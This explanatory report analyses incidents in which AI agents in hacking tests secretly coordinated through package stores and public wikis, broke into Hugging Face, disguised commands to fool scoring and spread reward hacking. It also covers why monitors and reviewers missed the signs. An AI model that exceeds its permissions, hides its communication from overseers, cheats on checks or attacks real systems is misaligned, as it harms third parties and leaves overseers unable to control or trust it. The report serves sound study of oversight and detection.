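The three matches differed in strength. Passwords of this kind are long random strings, so two inquiries would practically never find the same one by coincidence. But the agents had found some of their Hugging Face passwords exposed on the internet, and the password for the storage account had leaked too, so a second intruder who searched the same leaks could have found both. The match on the name of a server inside OpenAI added the most evidence because it depended least on the leaks, and it is much harder to see why a second intruder's activity would have involved that name.

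Suppose that on July 17, 200 organizations in the world were capable of the attack that Hugging Face had described. Someone at OpenAI who knew nothing else should have put the chance that the attack had come from OpenAI at about 1 in 200. Anyone who remembered that agents in a hacking test had taken over Artifactory three weeks before should have put it higher. Either chance would have been high enough to justify spending a few hours comparing records with Hugging Face.

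An earlier comparison would not have protected Hugging Face, which had cut off the intruders on July 13. It might have protected OpenAI, where agents gained full control of one of its research clusters on July 19. To prevent the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI would have had to act on what its staff saw in May, on June 27 or on July 5.

### What the agents had been doing

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to examine the agents' behavior. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the second message board between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

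Most of the agents that looked for help had impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. Within hours the agents had found a way to work out the hidden code for any task. But they concluded from a published description of the test that the scoring program would also check whether they had obtained the code by the intended method, although OpenAI's version had no such check. They spent days looking for a way to fool the check they expected, and broke into Hugging Face mainly for clues about how it worked.

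No person or program directed the agents' cooperation from the start. OpenAI had launched the agents separately, and they began to cooperate only after they found the board. One agent did become an important coordinator and issued about a tenth of the board's assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that led back to it. But a monitor searching for a mastermind would have been looking for the wrong thing, both here and in Orlando and colleagues' simulation, where agents coordinated without central orders.

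Catching the railway's intruder required pooling weak evidence, but a single transcript could have been enough to reveal that OpenAI's agents were communicating. Many of them said so in their chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it acts or answers. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board," one wrote. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. If there were 24,000, then one in 20 used the board, and someone who read 50 transcripts chosen at random would have had a 92% chance of picking at least one from an agent that used it. Each transcript was extremely long, so the reader would have needed an AI model's help.

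Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, had followed the news before she arrived. She later listed five things she had been wrong about. She had expected a few agents that had escaped separately, or several that one agent had started, but found 1,200 that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. She had read that agents were "leaving notes" for one another, and took this for a garbled reference to the summaries agents write for themselves, or to agents occasionally seeing one another's files, but they had several working message systems. She had also thought they attacked Hugging Face to steal answers, when most were trying to learn about the scoring.

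She was also surprised that some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest, and that others looked for ways to falsify the records of what they had done. About 7% of the transcripts contained commands that an agent had disguised as different ones. The disguises that the investigators noticed were small experiments, and the agents' stated aim was to deceive the scoring program, not people.

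Cotra's reading of the "notes" is the best example in this case of someone explaining away a correct report because an ordinary explanation seemed more likely. She did this even though she studies AI risk professionally and the report came after OpenAI had admitted responsibility for the attack. Her mistake did no damage because she was not responsible for monitoring the agents, but people inside OpenAI who saw a single note in May had less reason than she did to suspect anything larger.

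The investigation cannot explain why OpenAI's staff did not act sooner, because OpenAI limited it to June 26 through July 13 and excluded its own detection and response. As a result, most of what is public about who knew what comes from OpenAI. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, argued that these terms made a truly independent investigation impossible. David Krueger of the University of Montreal pointed out that groups like METR need a company's goodwill to keep their access.

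Wijk and colleagues acknowledge some limits of their investigation. They spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove unpublished information from their report, and they relied heavily on AI models to read the transcripts, though the models were often unreliable. They also write that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their drafting decisions. They stand by their conclusions. OpenAI invited them back twice when they said their data was incomplete, and gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts.

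### Spam on a German wiki

DseWiki is a German-language wiki for programmers that hardly anyone still used. OpenAI had apparently given some agents difficult research questions and allowed them to read the web but not to post on it. On May 24 they began posting on DseWiki anyway. On June 2 a moderator noticed pages full of links and deleted them as spam, according to the timeline in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026), which is based on a report by four researchers.

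The moderator's explanation was reasonable. Old wikis attract a lot of spam, and most of the evidence did not exist yet, since the agents made about 13,000 of their edits in the week after June 16. The agents also used many names. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, quotes the researchers' figure of 18,000 posts, and *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* reports 3,700 names, or about five posts per name. Deleting the pages was the right response to spam, and it was also much of what a volunteer could do about runaway agents.

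Later posts fit the spam explanation less well. About half the names suggested a connection with OpenAI, although anyone can choose a name like "OpenAIResearcher". On June 19, while the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, an agent warned the others and named a backup page beginning with ZZZ. Ordinary spam programs repost the same advertisement and rarely discuss the order in which a moderator is working. Anyone who had stopped to read this message among the thousands of others should have considered a stranger explanation much more likely.

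Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer in Austria, could in principle have compared several sites, because he provides hosting and software for six of the wikis that agents used, including DseWiki. But hosting a wiki does not involve reading it, and spam on six neglected wikis would not have looked unusual.

Two universities also had evidence. Satter and Seetharaman report in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that investigators later found traces of the agents on link shorteners, which turn long web addresses into short ones, at Vanderbilt University in Tennessee and the University of Toronto. Toronto said it was looking into the matter, and Vanderbilt did not respond. Neither university had any reason to connect odd entries in a link shortener with a German hobbyists' wiki. Only OpenAI could have had records of what the agents did on all these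 sites.

### Finding more once people knew to look

The four researchers found the wiki in late August. They included Sydney Von Arx, who runs an AI safety nonprofit called Nightingale, and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*. The attack on Hugging Face had made them wonder whether other agents had left traces on the internet. They had no specific site or phrase to search for, so they asked an AI model to suggest types of website where such agents might be able to post, then checked them.

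They published their report on September 4, and others found more sites within hours. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the wiki data to his own AI agent and told it to search for the same odd names and repeated phrases, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Satter and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that by September 9 six sets of investigators had each found more than ten sites. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18, and Von Arx's group counted 23.

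Most of these sites were obscure. A Massachusetts teacher had set up one in 2008 for a high school chemistry course, and agents made almost 30 edits to it between May and July. Agents also exchanged more than 100 messages about Iowa cancer statistics on some simple text-sharing pages, according to Nolan's *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (2026).

The investigators linked records by hand, and their evidence varied in strength. Two sites that contained the same long string of characters from the same week very probably had the same visitors, but two that shared a question about cancer in Iowa might only show that different companies had given their agents the same test. Some of the activity came from Microsoft's cloud computers, which OpenAI sometimes uses, as do a great many other customers. Axios reported that most of the volunteers' new sites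 had not been traced to any company and that much of the activity had no independent confirmation.

All this evidence had been on public websites since May or June, but nobody recognized it until people went looking. That supports the idea that what people believe is possible determines what they find. The volunteers' speed is weak support, because the September report had given them names and phrases to search for. The first search is better evidence, because Von Arx's group knew little more at the start than that agents had done something similar elsewhere, and that was enough to make the search seem worthwhile.

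OpenAI's technical report describes other early cases. On May 26, more than six weeks before the attack, agents doing unrelated work used passwords exposed on the internet to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI reviewed millions of model runs after the attack, so it may have found such cases only then. The cases show that there was evidence to find that spring, but they don't establish how much of it anyone noticed at the time.

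### When did OpenAI know about the wiki?

Activity on DseWiki stopped on June 22, apart from a short burst at the start of July. The researchers found that visitors connected with OpenAI web addresses had been to the site before the agents stopped, and inferred that employees had discovered the agents and shut them down. Their inference is plausible, though the test might have been due to end that day anyway.

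If the inference is right, someone at OpenAI knew by June 22 that agents were using a public wiki as a message board. Five days later, OpenAI's responders found agents using Artifactory the same way and decided that the test could continue. Anyone who knew about both discoveries should have been alarmed, but no published evidence shows that anyone knew about both.

OpenAI did not mention the wiki in its August reports. Two people familiar with the matter told Seetharaman and Satter, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, that officials had known about it for weeks and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face attack. Four people said that some investigators wanted a wider inquiry but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged investigation. It said that the wiki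 was unrelated to the Hugging Face attack and so did not belong in a report about it. It also said that the behavior resembled cases it had already disclosed and that the industry had no standard for reporting such incidents, and it promised to publish its own framework.

Critics wanted disclosure to be compulsory. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, noted that American transparency laws would not have covered these events. Representative Pat Ryan said that he and a colleague had asked OpenAI about similar cases after the Hugging Face attack and that the company had refused to answer. The European Union does require companies to report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki but would not say when. *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (Benton, 2026) reports that members of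 the European Parliament called on the EU's AI Office to use its new powers instead of relying on companies to report themselves. Willison found the idea of a cover-up baffling because the evidence was on dozens of public websites.

OpenAI's claim that the two incidents were unrelated may be misleading, even if different groups of agents were responsible, as the outside researchers also think. OpenAI suspects that its agents learned to set up message boards because it had trained them to cooperate through an approved tool, and the habit spread to situations where they did not have the tool. If the agents on the wiki had similar training, the two incidents had a common cause, so evidence of one was a reason to expect the other even though neither influenced the other.

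### Was disbelief to blame?

The sightings before July 20 failed to prevent the damage for different reasons.

| Date | Who had evidence | Did they realize that agents were communicating? | Why it went no further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI | Yes, in at least one case | Unknown |
| June 2 | The wiki's moderator | No | The posts looked like spam |
| June 27 | OpenAI's on-call responders | Yes | They advised that the test could continue |
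| July 5 | OpenAI's incident responders | Their leaders did not | They repaired the software and restarted the tests |
| July 17 | OpenAI staff who contacted Hugging Face | Not in connection with the attack | They asked as customers |

The decision of June 27 is the most important and the hardest to explain. An agent taking a hacking test will probably scan the network whether or not it is about to do anything dangerous, so the alert had a likelihood ratio not far from 1. Staff who run such tests presumably see a lot of alarming activity that turns out to be part of the exercise. OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts its responders handled that month, and without that number nobody can judge how unreasonable it was to let this one go. The message board, however, mattered even if the agents harmed nobody, because ExploitGym measures what each agent can do by itself and sharing work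 spoils the result.

Responders may also have believed that the agents could not get far. OpenAI writes that it designed the sandbox's controls around its understanding of the threat at the time. It now advises other organizations to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction. That advice suggests that people had been assuming it, though OpenAI gave it in hindsight. In late July a spokesperson called the incident "unprecedented", according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Even Larsen, whose forecast describes AI systems escaping human control, told Axios he had not expected such blatant misbehavior so soon.

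On July 5 the responders seem to have made a different mistake. They found a real flaw in Artifactory. Like the staff of the hospital whose computers failed, they had an explanation that was correct but incomplete. It led them to repair the software, but not to ask why the agents had attacked it. The agents in the next round of tests had trained while the first message board was working, and one of them built another board within about a day of the restart. The German navy made a similar choice when it kept changing its keys to guard against theft.

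Two of the causes had little to do with beliefs about the agents' abilities. OpenAI had switched off many of its usual safeguards to measure everything the models could do. It did not run its programs for monitoring chains of thought on these tests, although it was already using them on other work. OpenAI later calculated that the current version of this monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The company also had weak rules for passing on warnings. It concedes in its blog post that some early signals "should have" led to an earlier response, but uses the milder "could have" in its technical report, published the same day. Under its new rules, responders to the most serious alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

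A low prior may still have contributed to both. A company that thought its agents might organize an attack would probably have monitored the test more closely and told its responders whom to call. But reduced monitoring also saved effort and gave cleaner measurements, and companies neglect their procedures for passing on warnings even about dangers they fully believe in. In 2001, for example, the FBI and the CIA mishandled reports about terrorism even though they knew it was possible.

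On the published evidence, disbelief probably affected how seriously OpenAI's staff took the message board more than whether they noticed it. The best test of this would be the on-call staff's reasons for letting the test continue on June 27. OpenAI has not released those reasons and says it is still reviewing how it handled the early signals. If the staff thought the agents had no way out of the sandbox, they let the test continue because of a belief about what the agents could do. If they knew that agents had already reached the internet in May and thought it did not matter, they misjudged the danger of a capability they knew was real.

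## How well can automated monitoring find behavior nobody has described?

OpenAI's hacking tests involved tens of thousands of agents, and each agent left a transcript too long for a person to read quickly. With that much to read, a company has to let programs do most of the monitoring. A program can look for listed behaviors, as a virus scanner looks for known viruses, or it can learn what is normal and flag whatever is unusual. Computer security specialists call these methods signature detection and anomaly detection. A signature for "agents leaving notes in the package store" might have exposed OpenAI's message board in May, but someone would have had to think of it first. An anomaly detector doesn't need anyone to imagine the behavior, so it seems a natural way to catch behavior that monitors consider unlikely.

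### Two intrusions a day

The main obstacle is the number of false alarms. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson calculated how low a detector's false-alarm rate must be for it to be useful. He imagined a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, or 100,000 events of ten records each. Two of those events are intrusions, and one security officer with other duties handles the alerts. Even if the detector catches both intrusions, most of its alerts will be false unless its false-alarm rate is very low.

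| Harmless events flagged | False alarms a day | Real alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 2 | 17% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 2 | 67% |

This share falls much less when a detector misses some intrusions. If the detector in the last row caught only 70% of intrusions, 58% of its alerts would still be real. Axelsson thought most operators would lose faith in a system if half its alarms were false. He based this on research on power stations and factories, because nobody had tested it on security staff.

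The detectors of the time mostly fell short of his target. In the one study of anomaly detection he considered well founded, the false-alarm rates were at least ten times too high. The best signature detectors came close to the target, but in a large American military test their detection rates fell sharply on attacks that were new to them. Those results are old, but the arithmetic applies to any detector for something equally rare.

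It also means that the absence of alarms is not reassuring. A detector that never raised an alarm would be useless, yet it would classify 99,998 of every 100,000 events correctly.

Axelsson's example best fits quick attacks that leave few traces. He notes that someone using a stolen account could affect many more records. A program that combined the evidence from those records could manage with weaker evidence from each, as the railway office could by pooling its reports.

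### What familiar data cannot teach

An anomaly detector learns from familiar data, which may not contain the information it needs. Fang, Li and colleagues proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) that no program trained only on familiar data can learn to recognize every kind of unfamiliar data without some assumption about what the unfamiliar data are like.

Automated monitoring can miss behavior nobody has described partly because that behavior can produce the same data as familiar behavior. Suppose one in ten ordinary signal failures lasts exactly half an hour, and so does every failure an intruder causes. If an intruder causes half of all failures, about ten in eleven of the half-hour failures are the intruder's, and the detector should flag them. If an intruder causes one failure in a hundred, about ten in eleven are ordinary, and a detector meant to make the fewest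 mistakes should ignore them. Choosing between these rules requires a prior estimate of how often intruders cause failures. More training data on ordinary failures can't provide that estimate, because the data looks the same in both situations.

Detecting unfamiliar data can be impossible even if they never overlap with familiar data. Any set of examples has gaps, and something that falls in a gap may be an ordinary event that has not come up before or the first sign of something new. Knowing how common unfamiliar data are would not always solve the problem. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved similar limits for a score that does not depend on that rate, the same score Antonakaki and Ioannidis used on Telegram channels.

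These proofs rule out a universal detector, but a detector can still be useful under narrower assumptions. According to the 2022 paper, detection can work for images when the unfamiliar ones clearly differ from the familiar ones in content and style. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, describe several other assumptions that make detection possible. The simplest is that unfamiliar data lie at least a certain distance from familiar data. A detector can then accept anything within that distance of an example it has seen and flag everything else. It will never miss anything unfamiliar, and its false alarms will become rarer as it sees more examples. However, nobody can say in advance how many examples it will need unless the familiar data have a limited range. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may often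 work because real data meet conditions like these.

For a company monitoring AI agents, the distance assumption means that harmful behavior must look different from ordinary work. Many requests by OpenAI's agents may have looked normal because the agents used an approved password. But the agents were supposed to fetch software from the package store, not put files there. OpenAI's technical report dates the first file an agent wrote there to April 20, about three weeks before the first note to other agents. Nobody would have needed to imagine a message board to set an alert for every file an agent wrote to the store. The alert's value would have depended on how many harmless files it also flagged.

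### Having models read the transcripts

AI companies now use language models as monitors, which do not fit neatly into either category. A company can tell a model to look for "sabotage" or "deception", and the model may recognize a form of sabotage that nobody has described, much as a store detective can recognize a new way of stealing. But the instructions still affect what it looks for. OpenAI's list of behaviors for its monitors includes cheating, data theft and getting around safeguards, but not unauthorized messages between agents. OpenAI included those messages in a separate set of triggers for alerting senior staff, which it was developing after the Hugging Face attack.

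Much of this monitoring is "offline", meaning it happens after the agent has acted. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* (2026), a study by the AI policy research organization GovAI, describes the process. A monitor model reads the transcripts of agents working inside the company and flags any suspicious transcripts. Further filters may discard some of these. People read the rest and decide whether to act.

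OpenAI and Anthropic test the process with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts constructed to contain the kind of harm a badly behaved agent might do. According to GovAI, the published results are not enough for outsiders to judge how well the monitoring works. Anthropic reports how many synthetic attacks its monitors flag, but not how many reach a human reviewer. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of attacks, the filters keep half of those, and the reviewers recognize 80% of what they see. The company could truthfully report 90%, although its reviewers would recognize only 36% of the attacks.

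OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently. This is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious misbehavior, because the monitor might miss the same subtle cases they miss. GovAI knew of no other company that had published anything about its offline monitoring.

GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of agents' work they monitor, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human reviewers, the share of those that reviewers pass on for action, and the delay before detection. The first figure would have been important at OpenAI, since even a perfect monitor could not have found the message board in transcripts it never read. GovAI does not recommend publishing the number of false alarms, although Axelsson's argument implies that this number is essential. The other figures might reflect it indirectly, since a company overwhelmed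 by false alarms would probably have to filter more strictly.

GovAI also recommends that synthetic attacks resemble real ones. This is hardest for behavior nobody has described, because someone has to imagine an attack before writing it. A company could ask people who have not seen the monitor's instructions to write the attacks. This would at least test whether the monitor can recognize attacks its designers did not have in mind.

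OpenAI tested its monitoring on real behavior instead. It calculated that its present chain-of-thought monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. This is good evidence that the transcripts contained enough warning, but much weaker evidence that OpenAI would have caught the agents if it had switched on a monitor in June, because it revised the monitoring after the attack. OpenAI also says that hindsight helped it improve at finding this type of behavior in old transcripts, but it does not say how much of that improvement went into the monitor it tested.

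The finding also leaves out how often the monitor would have raised an alarm about harmless hacking tests. An alert helps only if someone acts on it, and OpenAI's staff let the test continue after the alert of June 27. A fairer way to evaluate the monitor would be to leave it unchanged until another incident occurs, then check whether it would have raised an alarm early enough.

### The exercises that were not sealed

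Anthropic tested some monitors on incidents it had not designed them for. On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during hacking exercises. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but a setup error had left it connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it.

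The reviewers who found these incidents also made an assumption about which exercises were sealed. Anthropic's alignment assessment of September 2026 explains that they first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which they believed Claude could have reached the internet. In August, while gathering transcripts for an outside investigation by METR, the company found another set with internet access, which included a fourth incident from January. Examining the first set more carefully would not have revealed this incident, because its transcript was not in that set.

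Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with hacking. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. They involved seven runs, or about one for every 69 million transcripts. If Claude had wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the transcripts it reviewed, people would have had about 9,200 false alarms to check. The initial scan was useful because it looked for evidence of internet access instead of relying on people's beliefs about which exercises had it.

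The same assumption affected one of the monitors. Anthropic gave the Mythos 5 transcript to its offline monitor, designed mainly to detect catastrophic sabotage but also to catch unusually reckless actions. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its chain of thought that its surroundings were simulated, so the monitor treated the attack as permitted. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

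Removing the reasoning would not be a good general rule, however. In another of the incidents, involving an unreleased research model, the actions and results alone did not trigger an alarm, and the monitor raised one only because the model's chain of thought described the harm it was causing. Running the monitor both with and without the chain of thought would have caught both incidents, though probably with more false alarms.

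Anthropic's reviewers had initially accepted Mythos 5's explanation too. In July the company wrote that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what the models had written. It now thinks the models interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing.

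One of Anthropic's experiments complicates the case for pooling evidence. Anthropic showed each result from the incident to a fresh copy of Mythos 5, without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely than the original to recognize signs of a real system, even though the original had seen all the results together. Heuer made a similar observation about analysts who follow a problem from its unclear beginnings. Pooling helps only if the monitor keeps the evidence separate from its earlier conclusions, and a long transcript mixes the two.

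Other monitors did better at catching the incidents, but some would have been of little use in a hacking exercise. The filters that stop Claude's users from carrying out cyberattacks would have blocked all three incidents disclosed in July. But they reacted to the opening instructions, which described a hacking exercise, so they would presumably have blocked harmless exercises too. Among hacking exercises, an alarm is therefore about as likely in a harmless one as in one that leads to an incident (a likelihood ratio close to 1). Anthropic does not use the filters in such tests because they flag so much. Its monitors that detect escapes from test environments also caught the incidents reliably, but the company built them recently, so this result has the same weakness as OpenAI's.

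### Cheating that passes from agent to agent

Each of Anthropic's incidents involved one agent working alone. Reviewing one transcript at a time works better for such cases than for a group like OpenAI's, whose agents read one another's messages. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured how much an agent's behavior can depend on what it has seen other agents do. The study consisted of 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running the same OpenAI model.

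Each agent received a programming task with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade cheating, such as writing code to produce the wrong answer the test expected, and allowed the agent to stop and report the problem. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier work, 94% of agents who had seen the automatic checker accept a teammate's cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work.

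A company that tested this model one agent at a time would therefore badly underestimate how much a team of agents might cheat. If each of 16 agents has a 7% chance of cheating, there is a 69% chance that at least one of them will. Once the checker accepts that cheat and the other agents see it, the 7% figure is a poor predictor of what they will do.

In one experiment, catching individual cheats did not stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Other agents then saw the cheats in the shared record, nearly all marked as rejected, and 59 of 172 still cheated. The reviewer did not keep the rejected work away from the other agents, and Vaid did not test whether removing it would have stopped the spread.

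Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the work of six neighbors. One agent in each network cheated in every round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A reviewer who recorded only whether each agent cheated could calculate the overall rate but would miss this difference, because finding it requires a record of which agents saw whose work. Agents were not randomly assigned to have cheating neighbors, so the comparison alone does not prove that cheating spread between them. The experiments in which Vaid showed agents the same cheat and changed only its label give stronger evidence, because more agents copied the cheat when it was labeled as accepted by the checker.

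These results may not apply to every group of agents. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. When the agents in the large networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rules.

It is also unclear how much the behavior of OpenAI's agents spread in this way. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* argues that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The board may therefore have attracted agents that were already misbehaving more than it led others to misbehave. In either case, a monitor would have had reason to compare the agents' transcripts, because agents that found the board would have had its messages in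 common.

Sometimes the behavior of the whole group is the best clue. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that worked on mathematical proofs and shared a library of accepted ones. One agent found a way to change the meaning of a theorem's symbols so that an unproven statement became trivially true. The checker accepted the false proofs, and the platform added them to the library, where other agents found them. The group soon appeared to have solved all 34 of its remaining problems. A monitor could have flagged such sudden success without knowing about the trick.

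Counting alerts across a group can also make a weak monitor useful. Suppose 24,000 agents take a test and 1,200 of them use a secret message board. A monitor flags 1 in 100 of the harmless transcripts and 1 in 20 of those from agents that used the board, which produces 228 false alarms and 60 real ones. Investigating a single alert would probably turn up nothing, since about four in five are false. But a test without a message board would produce about 240 alerts, and chance alone would raise that to 288 or more only about once in a thousand tests, so the total would justify a closer look. A high total might still have a harmless cause, such as a software update that made thousands of agents behave oddly on the same day.

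## What does it cost to suspect a hidden actor too readily?

A high number of alerts can have a harmless cause, and a monitor that assumes otherwise may accuse an innocent person. In 2001, staff at a children's hospital in The Hague noticed that one nurse, Lucia de Berk, had been on duty for all eight of a ward's recent deaths and resuscitations. Police arrested her that December, and in 2004 an appeal court convicted her of seven murders and three attempted murders. She spent more than six years in prison and was acquitted at a retrial in 2010.

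### One in 342 million

Henk Elffers, a law psychologist who advised the court on statistics, calculated a 1 in 342 million chance of so many incidents happening on de Berk's shifts by coincidence. He used records from the children's ward and from two wards of another hospital where she had worked.

| Ward | All shifts | De Berk's shifts | All incidents | Incidents on her shifts | Chance of at least that many by luck |
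|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's hospital | 1,029 | 142 | 8 | 8 | 1 in 9 million |
| Red Cross Hospital, ward 41 | 366 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 in 73 |
| Red Cross Hospital, ward 42 | 339 | 58 | 14 | 5 | 1 in 14 |

The chances in the last column assume that an incident was equally likely on every shift, no matter who was working. Elffers multiplied the first chance by 27, because any of the 27 nurses on the children's ward might have attracted suspicion, which made it about 1 in 335,000. He then multiplied the three chances together.

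The last step was a mistake because it makes any nurse look more suspicious the more hospitals she works in. Suppose a nurse has an ordinary record at 20 hospitals, with a one in two chance at each of seeing at least as many incidents as she did. Multiplying those 20 chances gives less than one in a million. Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong (2010), in *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)*, combined the three wards instead and got 1 in 3.8 million.

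They then dropped the assumption that all nurses are alike. An incident starts with a call to a doctor, and some nurses call sooner than others. Nurses also told them that dying patients tend to die on the shifts of nurses they feel comfortable with. An average nurse working de Berk's 201 shifts would have seen 3.13 incidents. If nurses' incident rates follow an exponential distribution, the chance of seeing at least *k* incidents is (3.13 / 4.13)<sup>*k*</sup>. For de Berk's 14 incidents, that is 1 in 49. If 27 nurses each worked 201 shifts, the chance that at least one saw 14 or more would be 43%.

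The figure of 1 in 49 is uncertain too, because nobody had measured how much nurses differ. Gill and colleagues call the variation in their model modest, but it implies that in two-thirds of random pairs of nurses, one has at least twice the other's rate. If nurses differ less than that, de Berk's record was more unusual than 1 in 49.

The probability that de Berk was innocent also depends on how rare murderous nurses are, so neither figure gives it alone. If one nurse in 100,000 is a serial killer, and a killer is certain to see at least 14 incidents, the odds of guilt are about 3,400 to 1 with Elffers's figure and about 1 to 2,000 with the figure of 1 in 49.

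### Suspicion in the data

The counts were also unreliable. Nobody had formally defined an incident, and investigators relied partly on the memories of staff who knew what the investigators were looking for. The investigators discarded incidents that had happened outside de Berk's shifts. According to *Statistical issues in Serial Killer Nurse cases* (2021), several medical experts classified incidents as suspicious explicitly because she had been present.

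The children's hospital recorded no incidents in the 887 shifts that de Berk did not work. If staff had forgotten one, the chance of 1 in 9 million would become 1 in 1.1 million, and if they had forgotten eight, it would be about 1 in 1,900. Elffers also assumed that the ward had an unusual number of incidents. There had been even more two years earlier, when the ward had a different name, but the hospital's director did not tell the investigators.

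The railway's clerk went wrong by judging each report separately. The Dutch investigators pooled their evidence, but their suspicion of de Berk influenced which events they counted, so the total partly reflected that suspicion.

The appeal court said that it had not relied on statistics, but it reasoned that once one or two murders had been proved, it could treat the others as proved because so many incidents were very unlikely to occur on one nurse's shifts. The direct evidence was poor. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence* (2022) describes weak toxicological evidence for two patients, and diary entries about "a very great secret" and a "compulsion" that investigators thought sinister. Toxicology had helped to convict Shipman, but de Berk was acquitted mainly because the argument that a patient had been poisoned collapsed.

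### Angleton's mole

James Angleton ran the CIA's counterintelligence staff from 1954 to 1974. He had reason to worry about traitors, since his friend Kim Philby, a senior British intelligence officer, had turned out to be a Soviet agent. According to *A Fixation on Moles* (Royden, 2011), an article from the CIA's archives, Angleton became convinced that the KGB had penetrated the agency at high levels and was using what it learned there to run false agents against it.

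Much of this theory came from Anatoliy Golitsyn, a KGB officer who defected in 1961 and warned that later defectors would be fakes sent to discredit him. When another KGB officer, Yuri Nosenko, defected in 1964 and contradicted him, Angleton took this as confirmation of the warning. The CIA held Nosenko in harsh confinement for more than three years before concluding that he was genuine.

Golitsyn's warning had some basis, because intelligence services do send false defectors. But it meant that a genuine defector who disagreed with him would look exactly like a fake. The CIA never found the high-level mole. The search damaged the careers of loyal officers and made the CIA distrust Soviet citizens who offered to help it. Congress later allowed the agency to compensate some of the officers.

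Angleton's hunt for moles may also have protected a real traitor. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling the names of Soviet sources to the KGB in 1985, and the agency took almost nine years to catch him. Many accounts blame part of the delay on the CIA's reluctance to repeat that hunt.

### Iraq's weapons

American intelligence agencies overcorrected on Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that they had badly underestimated Saddam Hussein's weapons programs. In October 2002 they concluded that he had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding his nuclear program, but searchers found no active programs after the 2003 invasion. Jervis (2010) argues in *Why Intelligence Fails* that the agencies were wrong mainly because their conclusion seemed so plausible. Saddam had used chemical weapons before and had no other obvious reason to obstruct inspectors.

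Analysts knew they were seeing less than a full weapons program, but they assumed that Iraq was hiding the rest. In one memo, the CIA treated years of fruitless searches for biological weapons plants as a sign that the plants were "well hidden". Analysts interpreted intercepted orders to remove traces of banned weapons as evidence of a cover-up, although Iraq could also have been trying to show that it had given up the weapons. Iraq had deceived inspectors in the past, but in Jervis's view, analysts were wrong to treat present deception as a fact rather than a hypothesis to test.

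Some of the evidence about Iraq's weapons was circular. An Iraqi in Germany, code-named Curveball, invented a story about mobile biological weapons laboratories. Some CIA officers left analysts to judge his reliability by whether his reports fit the other evidence. The analysts then used his reports to strengthen their conclusions, including their estimates of Iraq's chemical weapons. His story may have fit so well because he had done research on the internet. Analysts also overestimated how many sources they had, because descriptions of the same source could vary from report to report.

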